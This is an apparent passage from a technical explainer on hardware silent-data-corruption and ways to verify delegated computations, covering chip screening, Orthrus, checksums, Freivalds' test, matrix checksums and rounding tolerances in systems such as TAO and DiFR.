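AEGIS also warns of unusual numbers that don't prove a fault. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs whose faults engineers could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over a month, but no offline tool could find anything wrong with it. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and were probably false alarms. AEGIS also once raised an alarm over a software bug, because the bug changed the result of a repeated calculation.

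An operator has to decide what to do with a chip that is suspected, but not confirmed, to be defective. Keeping it out of service may waste a good chip, but returning it to service risks more wrong answers, which the operator now has reason to expect. Wrong answers seem the worse risk for delegated work, since the client relies on the server and usually can't see its history. The operator could still use the chip for jobs where errors are easy to notice and fix.

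### How long a bad chip stays in use

Suppose a chip becomes defective at a random moment, the operator tests it every T days, and each test catches the defect with probability c. On average, the next test comes after T/2 days. If that test misses the defect, the chip stays in use for another T days, and so on. The average time before the operator catches it is

T/2 + T(1/c − 1) = T(1/c − 1/2)

| Time between tests | If every test catches the defect | If half of them do |
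|---|---|---|
| 180 days, as with Fleetscanner | 90 days | 270 days |
| 90 days, as at Alibaba | 45 days | 135 days |
| 15 days, roughly Ripple's pace | 7.5 days | 22.5 days |

The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the defect. If the tests never create the conditions in which a chip fails, the chip stays in service until something else exposes the defect. Some of Alibaba's defective processors passed several rounds of regular tests before a later round caught them.

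A failed test also doesn't show when the chip became defective. An operator that finds a bad chip today can't be sure last month's jobs were correct, even if the chip has passed a test since then. The problem is greatest after an operator introduces a better test, because the chips that fail it may have been defective all along. A careful operator would record which chips ran which jobs, so it could warn affected clients or repeat their work.

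### Defects that many servers share

Screening can expose an error that two servers share, which comparing their results can't. If both servers return 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, their results agree, but a test against the known answer, 156, fails on both. Alibaba used such tests to find that the same arctangent instruction was suspect on two chips of one model.

Whether a test can do this depends on how it recognizes a wrong result. Assuming that the test triggers the fault, the methods compare as follows:

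| Check | Defect in one core | Design error in every chip of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the calculation | Misses errors that cancel out | Misses errors that cancel out |
| Compare two cores of one chip | Finds it | Misses it if both cores give the same wrong answer |
| Repeat the instruction, as ITHICA does | Finds it if the two results differ | Finds it only if the two results differ |
| Compare with an answer from different hardware | Finds it | Finds it |

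Engineers often get the known answer for a test by running it on a machine they believe to be healthy. If they had used a flawed Pentium to calculate the expected result of Coe's division, every other flawed Pentium would have passed and a correct 486 would have failed. They can avoid this by calculating the answer on a different design, or with software that doesn't use the instruction they are testing.

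Engineers might not believe a screening test at first, even when its result is correct. If every chip of one model failed a new test on the same day, they would probably suspect the test before the chips, and they would often be right to.

Two operators that buy the same chips and screen them with the same vendor's test suite will probably miss the same kinds of defect. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured it, but it has some support. Mitra and colleagues say that the tests used by chip makers and large operators are sometimes too similar. Wang and colleagues know of defective processors that none of the manufacturer's 633 tests can detect, and another company using the same suite would presumably miss such processors too.

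A simple example shows what a shared gap does to a client who compares two servers. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of defect, and each server's chip is defective with probability p. Without screening, the probability that both chips have the same kind of defect is p²/10. Now suppose both operators use a suite that catches nine of the ten kinds. Each chip is then defective with probability p/10, but any two defective chips must have the tenth kind. The probability that both have the same defect is

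(p/10)² = p²/100

Screening has made a shared defect ten times less likely, so the client is better off with it. But among the defective chips that remain, every pair with one chip from each operator now has the same kind of defect, compared with one pair in ten before screening. If the two operators had used equally good test suites that missed different kinds of defect, no pair would match. A client choosing between servers with similar hardware therefore has some reason to prefer operators who write their own tests or use different suites.

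## Which run-time checks catch faults that servers share?

Repeating a calculation on the same kind of chip with the same software usually can't expose a fault that both runs share. A client can do better by testing the answer against a mathematical rule that every correct answer obeys, or by having different hardware and software redo the work. Such rules exist only for some calculations, though. Different chips also round their results differently, so comparing those results can miss small errors.

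All of these are run-time checks, which examine the results of real jobs instead of test programs.

### Running the job two or three times

An operator can run a job twice to detect an error, or three times to correct it by majority vote, which doubles or triples the computation. Wang and colleagues think that is too much for most applications, given how few CPUs are defective, but say it may suit a small number of critical applications.

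The faults these checks catch depend on where the copies run. Suppose three copies compute the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which is 156, and every core of one chip has a flaw that gives 0. If two of the copies run on that chip, the results are 0, 0 and 156, and 0 wins the vote. Running each copy on a different chip gives 0, 156 and 156, so the right answer wins. This is a realistic worry because about half of Alibaba's defective CPUs had defects in every core.

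Repeating the work on the same core is weaker still, because a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer both times. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthrus*, point out that two older tools, PASC and SEI, work this way because their designers were concerned with transient errors. TrainSDC, which Xia and colleagues propose for protecting AI training, has a similar weakness because it repeats the calculation of the queries and keys on the same GPU. Together with its other checks, this slows training by only 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. But the method assumes that a fault won't affect both runs identically, and the researchers tested it only with transient faults.

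### How Orthrus checks part of a program

Liu and colleagues' system, Orthrus, saves time by repeating only the operations that handle users' data. In Memcached, a widely used program that stores data in memory, these include "get", "set" and "remove". The rest of the program has more than 20 times as much code, but it handles network traffic and interprets requests, and only passes the data along.

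A programmer marks the operations to check and the types of data they use, which took fewer than 20 changed lines in each application. Each time a marked operation runs, Orthrus does the following:

- It logs the inputs and outputs, and keeps the old version of any data that the operation changes.
- It sends the log to a different core.
- That core runs the operation again on the old data and compares the results.

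Because Orthrus keeps the old versions, the second run can happen later and in any order. If the machine is too busy to repeat everything, Orthrus checks a sample, prioritizing operations it hasn't checked recently and those with floating-point or vector instructions. In the rest of the program, it uses checksums to detect whether the data has changed in transit.

Liu and colleagues tested Orthrus on four applications, with injected errors modelled on those at Alibaba. They compared it with running a full copy of each application on a second server. Both methods had as many cores for checking as the application itself used when the researchers counted the errors:

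| | Orthrus | Full copy on another server |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, relative to no checking | 1.04 times | 2.0 times |
| Memory, relative to no checking | 1.25 times | 2.1 times |
| Injected errors caught, out of 2,491 | 2,431 (97.6%) | 2,472 (99.2%) |

Nearly all the errors that only the full copy caught were in the part of the program that Orthrus doesn't rerun. For example, an error there could make the program skip an operation, which would leave Orthrus with nothing to rerun and no damaged data for a checksum to detect.

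Few operators would set aside many cores for checking. Orthrus caught 87% of the errors on average with one checking core, 91% with two and 96% with four. The lowest rate with one checking core was 78%, for an application that ran on 16 cores and produced far more work than one core could check.

In Memcached, Orthrus finished its check an average of 1.6 microseconds after the operation. By default, the application doesn't wait for the check, so a wrong answer can reach a user before the check finishes. An optional safe mode holds results back until Orthrus has checked them.

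For delegated work, the main weakness of Orthrus is that it normally does the second run on another core of the same CPU. Liu and colleagues chose this because each core has its own arithmetic units and the cores can share logs quickly. They consider it unlikely that two cores would corrupt data in exactly the same way. Alibaba's results cast some doubt on this, since all 16 cores of one defective CPU failed the same tests. The detection rates don't cover this case because the injected faults imitated a single bad core. Operators can move the second run to a separate CPU, which would probably solve most of the problem but be somewhat slower.

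Liu and colleagues also base the sampling on the assumption that an operation that has passed several checks will keep passing. This may not hold, because whether a defective core fails can depend on its temperature and on the instructions that ran just before. Orthrus partly accounts for this by tracking an operation separately for each part of the program that calls it.

Both runs use the same code and the same chip design, so Orthrus normally misses a library bug or a design error like the Pentium's.

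### Why a checksum can confirm the wrong data

A checksum is a short number computed from a piece of data. If a later calculation gives a different checksum, the data has probably changed. Alibaba's cloud business requires developers to check user data this way after every read or write, according to Liu and colleagues.

The timing of a checksum matters. A very simple checksum is the last digit of the sum of a number's digits. The digits of 156 add up to 12, so its checksum is 2.

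| What happens | Stored number | Stored checksum | Checksum on reading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 156 | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| Storage changes 156 to 158 | 158 | 2 | 4 | Rejected |
| The CPU computes 158 instead of 156 | 158 | 4 | 4 | Accepted |

In the last case, the error occurred before the checksum was computed, so the checksum matches the wrong number, and a stronger checksum wouldn't help. The hashes in refereed delegation have the same limit, because a server with a defective core commits to a wrong state.

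A CPU error can also lose data without changing it. Many data stores use a hash of a record's name to decide where to keep the record. Liu and colleagues explain that if the CPU gets this hash wrong, the record can end up in the wrong place, where later searches never find it. The record's own checksum would still be valid.

Defective CPUs can also miscalculate the checksum itself. Common checksum programs use vector instructions, which are among the operations these CPUs tend to get wrong. Wang and colleagues report that a few of Alibaba's processors sometimes computed wrong checksums, which led an application to treat its data as corrupt and keep repeating requests. They also warn that erasure coding, which rebuilds lost data from the surviving pieces, doesn't detect corruption, so one corrupted piece can spoil the data it helps to rebuild.

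Checksums are still useful for data that should stay the same as it moves between machines, but they can't show that a computer produced the right data.

### Checking an answer without repeating the work

Some answers are much easier to check than to compute. If a flawed Pentium multiplies its quotient from Coe's division by the divisor, the result is 256 less than the dividend. The Pentium multiplied correctly, so the same chip could have run this check. The check would have caught the error even if every server were a flawed Pentium and returned the same wrong quotient.

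A similar rule would catch the faulty core at Facebook. The core correctly gave 142 as the whole-number part of 1.1^52, so 1.1^52 lies between 142 and 143, and 1.1^53, which is 1.1 times larger, must lie between 156.2 and 157.3. The rule would reject the core's answer of 0 for 1.1^53, but it would accept a wrong answer of 157.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition of such checks in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f, and a user wants to check its answer for an input x. A program checker can run P on x and on other inputs of its choice. For any number k that the user picks, it must meet two conditions:

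- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
- If P(x) is not f(x), the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may either accept the answer or report a fault. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to grow more slowly with input size than that of the fastest known program for f. This prevents the checker from simply computing f again, which might repeat the same mistake.

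Their best-known example checks whether two networks, G and H, have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose P reports that they don't. The checker picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels at random, and has P check whether the result has the same structure as G. If P's report was right, the answer should be yes for a shuffled G and no for a shuffled H. If the report was wrong, nobody can tell a shuffled G from a shuffled H, so P gives the expected answer only half the time. A wrong report has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

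The definition assumes that the checker runs correctly. A check that uses the same faulty operation can miss the error, as when a core's encryption and decryption errors cancel out. Many calculations also have no known checker that is fast enough to be useful.

### Checksums inside a matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication does have a cheap check. The standard method, algorithm-based fault tolerance, goes back to work by Huang and Abraham in 1984. Suppose a server multiplies these matrices and gets the last entry wrong:

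A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Correct product: AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Server's answer: C = [[19, 22], [43, 54]]

The client adds up each row of B, which gives (11, 15), and multiplies A by this vector to get (41, 93). These should be the row sums of the product. The row sums of C are 41 and 97, so the second row contains an error of 4.

A second checksum can locate the error within the row. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes one that weights each entry by its position. With weights of 1 and 2, the second row should add up to 43 + 2 × 50 = 143. The client can calculate this sum from A and B without knowing the product. In C, the weighted sum is 43 + 2 × 54 = 151, an error of 8. Since 8 is twice the error of 4 in the unweighted sum, the error must be in the second column, and subtracting 4 from that entry restores 50.

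This correction assumes one error per row. If the second row were (47, 46) instead of (43, 50), the two errors would cancel and the plain sum would still be 93. In tests on an Nvidia V100 GPU, *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) found that the standard method always corrected one error but couldn't correct two, with an overhead of 18% to 29%. A more elaborate code corrected both errors, with an overhead of 24% to 37%.

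### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomized version of this check in the late 1970s. The client picks a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, each with equal probability. She computes A(Br) and Cr, and rejects C if they differ. For the matrices above, there are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
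| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 54) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 97) | Yes |

The vector (1, 0) selects only the first column, which is correct, so it misses the error. The test catches the error half the time.

For any wrong product, the chance is at least a half. Let D = C − AB, so that D contains the errors. The test misses them only if Dr = 0. Since C is wrong, D has some entry d that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. Fix every entry of r except the one in position j, and let s be what the other entries contribute to row i of Dr. That row then comes to

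s, if the remaining entry of r is 0

s + d, if it is 1

These two values differ by d, so they can't both be zero, and at least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error.

If the client repeats the test k times with new random vectors, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most 1/2^k. This is below one in 1,000 after ten tests and below one in a million after 20. The client can also draw each entry of r from m different numbers instead of two. At most one of those numbers can make the row zero, so a single test then misses an error with probability at most 1/m.

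Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while one test takes at most 3n². For n = 4,096, the matrix product takes about 69 billion multiplications and each test takes at most about 50 million, so 20 tests add about 1.5%.

The probability of catching a wrong product depends on the client's random choice of r, not on how the error arose, so it is the same if 100 servers return the same wrong product because of a shared library bug or design error. The client doesn't need a second server. She should choose r only after she receives C, since a dishonest server that knew r could invent a wrong product that passes.

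The proof also requires the client's own arithmetic to be right. Suppose the server's chip computes 4 × 8 as 36 instead of 32, which would explain the wrong entry, since 3 × 6 + 36 = 54. If the client's chip has the same flaw and she tests with the vector (0, 1), she calculates 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 again, gets 54, and accepts the wrong product. Only (1, 1) still exposes the error, because she then calculates 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 instead. In a large matrix, a random vector mixes so many entries that the test would rarely repeat the original multiplications, but using a different chip and separately written code is still safer.

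Freivalds' test checks only the matrix multiplications in a neural network. If an earlier error has changed input matrix A or B, the server can multiply the wrong matrices correctly and pass the test. Most of ByteDance's defective GPUs first failed in operations other than matrix multiplication.

### What rounding does to matrix checks

With integers, as in models compressed to 8 bits, the two sides of a matrix check match exactly unless something went wrong. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes them differ slightly even on a fault-free chip. The client then has to choose a threshold for the difference, and a lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms.

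The usual threshold comes from a mathematical limit on rounding errors. Khosla explains in *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) that this limit works only if the number of products in each sum, multiplied by the format's rounding error, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, this value is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, so the limit gives no usable threshold for bfloat16.

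Khosla therefore measured the differences on a healthy GPU. He ran 20,000 multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which gave about 80 million row checks, and set a threshold meant to cause one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in finished products:

| Bit flipped | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
| Sign | 155 of 200 |
| One of the last three fraction bits | 0 of 600 |

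The check missed flips in the last three bits, which changed a number by 0.4% to 3%. Storing a number in bfloat16 can itself change it by up to 0.4%. By a rough calculation, these random changes add up to about a tenth of a typical entry across the 4,096 entries in a row, which is more than enough to hide a 3% change in one of them.

The same paper describes a software mistake that can make a check pass when it should most clearly fail. If the check produces a value that isn't finite, comparing that value with a threshold can give the result "not above the threshold". Khosla found this mistake in his own analysis code, where it had lowered some detection rates by as much as 14 percentage points.

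Checksums also did poorly in tests on defective hardware. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues' checksums missed the errors on 14 of their 15 faulty servers, even in 32-bit arithmetic. Ma and colleagues think the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding error, though some of the faults may also have been outside the matrix multiplications.

If a design error makes every chip of a model add numbers inaccurately, a threshold measured on "healthy" chips of that model will include the inaccuracy. The client can avoid this by computing the expected values on a different chip design or in exact arithmetic.

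### Comparing different chips and libraries

For calculations with no quick mathematical check, the client can have the work repeated on different hardware with different software. Two designs that don't share the faulty library or circuit are unlikely to give the same wrong answer, though their correct answers are also unlikely to match exactly.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100) running the vendor's library computed slightly different scores for a language model's possible next tokens, although the chosen token was usually the same. When the researchers fixed the order of every sum, the results of the model's linear layers (its main matrix multiplications) matched bit for bit across three GPU generations. But like RepOps, this method requires every server to follow the same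 rules and usually to run the same library.

The alternative is to accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works like refereed delegation but with a tolerance for each operator in a neural network. A server publishes its result, and anyone who re-runs the model can challenge it if the difference is too large. The two sides then narrow the dispute to a single operator. TAO has two ways to decide how much difference to allow for that operator.

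One limit is theoretical. When a computer adds n numbers one after another, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from one rounding. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, that is about 0.024% of that sum. Real rounding errors partly cancel, so TAO normally uses a limit of about 4u√n times that sum, which in this example is about 0.0015%, or 16 times tighter. Under a statistical model of rounding, the error stays within this limit at least 99.9% of the time.

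The other tolerance is measured. To set it, Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four kinds of Nvidia GPU, took the largest differences between any two GPUs, and tripled them. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. If a disputed result is within the theoretical limit, a committee re-runs the operator and votes using the measured tolerance.

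TAO slowed a model with eight billion parameters by 0.3%, and no honest run led to a dispute in tests on 1,000 inputs. But someone still has to re-run the model to find an error, and a dispute requires the challenger to do a further 0.4 to 1.2 times the computing of one run.

### How much can hide inside a tolerance?

Many errors on Alibaba's defective CPUs were small enough to pass a check that allows small differences between results. For a 32-bit floating-point number close to 1, a tolerance of 0.001% would hide a flip in any of the last seven fraction bits, and a tolerance of 0.1% would hide one in any of the last 14.

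Whether an error small enough to pass a tolerance check matters depends on the job. Yao and colleagues tried to change models' answers by adding the most damaging errors they could find at many operators at once. None of these attacks succeeded within the measured tolerances. Within the 4u√n limits, up to 2.4% succeeded against one language model, and within the worst-case limits, up to 58.6% succeeded against another model. Errors from hardware faults aren't chosen to do the most harm, so one that fits inside a tight tolerance will rarely change a model's answer. Such errors are more worrying in training, where small differences can grow over thousands of steps.

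TAO assumes that every chip follows the floating-point standard, but a defective chip doesn't always do so. Yao and colleagues tested TAO on deliberate changes rather than faulty hardware. The committee will also vote for the wrong result if most of its members use the same flawed chip design.

Allowing more kinds of hardware can also loosen the tolerance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that re-runs a language model with the same random numbers that the provider used to choose tokens. The random numbers add a bonus to each token's score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. If the provider chose a token with a total of 7.30 when the verifier's best was 7.31, rounding could explain the difference. A total of 4 would probably mean that something else went wrong.

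More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and after 300 tokens the method almost perfectly detected models compressed to 4-bit numbers. But accepting honest results from both A100 and H200 GPUs widened the range of results treated as normal. For one model, this made it harder to detect a small change in how randomly the provider chose tokens.

The method averages scores over many tokens, so it is better at finding a persistent bug than a rare hardware error. Persistent bugs are a danger to replicas that share software. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Replicas with the same bug could all have agreed with each other, but a verifier with separate software would have had a good chance of noticing the bug.

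### Recording which way each number was rounded

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, show how to check training without a wide tolerance. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic, rounds the results to 32 bits and records how it rounded borderline values. An auditor on a different GPU can then copy those rounding decisions and get identical weights.

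The method worked for every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, on an image model with 23 million parameters and on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The records for GPT-2 came to about 18 MB per step. The auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of the records went unused.

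An auditor that copies the trainer's rounding decisions can miss a very small error. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the correct value is 1.3. A faulty trainer computes 1.6 and records that it rounded up to 2. Under the published rule, the auditor computes 1.3 but follows the record and also rounds up to 2. The hidden error can't be larger than one step between neighbouring rounded numbers, which for 32-bit numbers near 1 is about 0.00001%. The auditor could catch most of these errors by copying a decision only when its own value is also close to the rounding boundary.

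Larger errors change the weights and so lead to a dispute, unless the auditor's hardware and software produce the same error. Srivastava and colleagues used GPUs from one manufacturer and the same training software throughout, so their experiments don't show how well the method works between separately written libraries.

### Matching the check to the fault

The table below shows whether each check would expose an error in the client's job. In the second fault column, both servers run on the same defective chip. The results for the last three checks apply when whoever runs them uses sound hardware of a different design.

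| Check | One defective core | Two servers on one defective chip | Bug in a shared library | Error in a shared chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat on the same core | Only if the error changes | Only if the error changes | No | Rarely |
| Repeat on another core, as Orthrus does | Usually | Only if the cores fail differently | No | Rarely |
| Compare the two servers' answers | Almost always | Only if the cores fail differently | No | Rarely |
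| Add a checksum to the finished result | No | No | No | No |
| Repeat with the same library, requiring identical bits | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Repeat with another library, allowing a tolerance | If the error exceeds the tolerance | If the error exceeds the tolerance | If the error exceeds the tolerance | If the error exceeds the tolerance |
| Freivalds' test with separate code, repeated 20 times | Yes, for exact matrix products | Yes, for exact matrix products | Yes, for exact matrix products | Yes, for exact matrix products |
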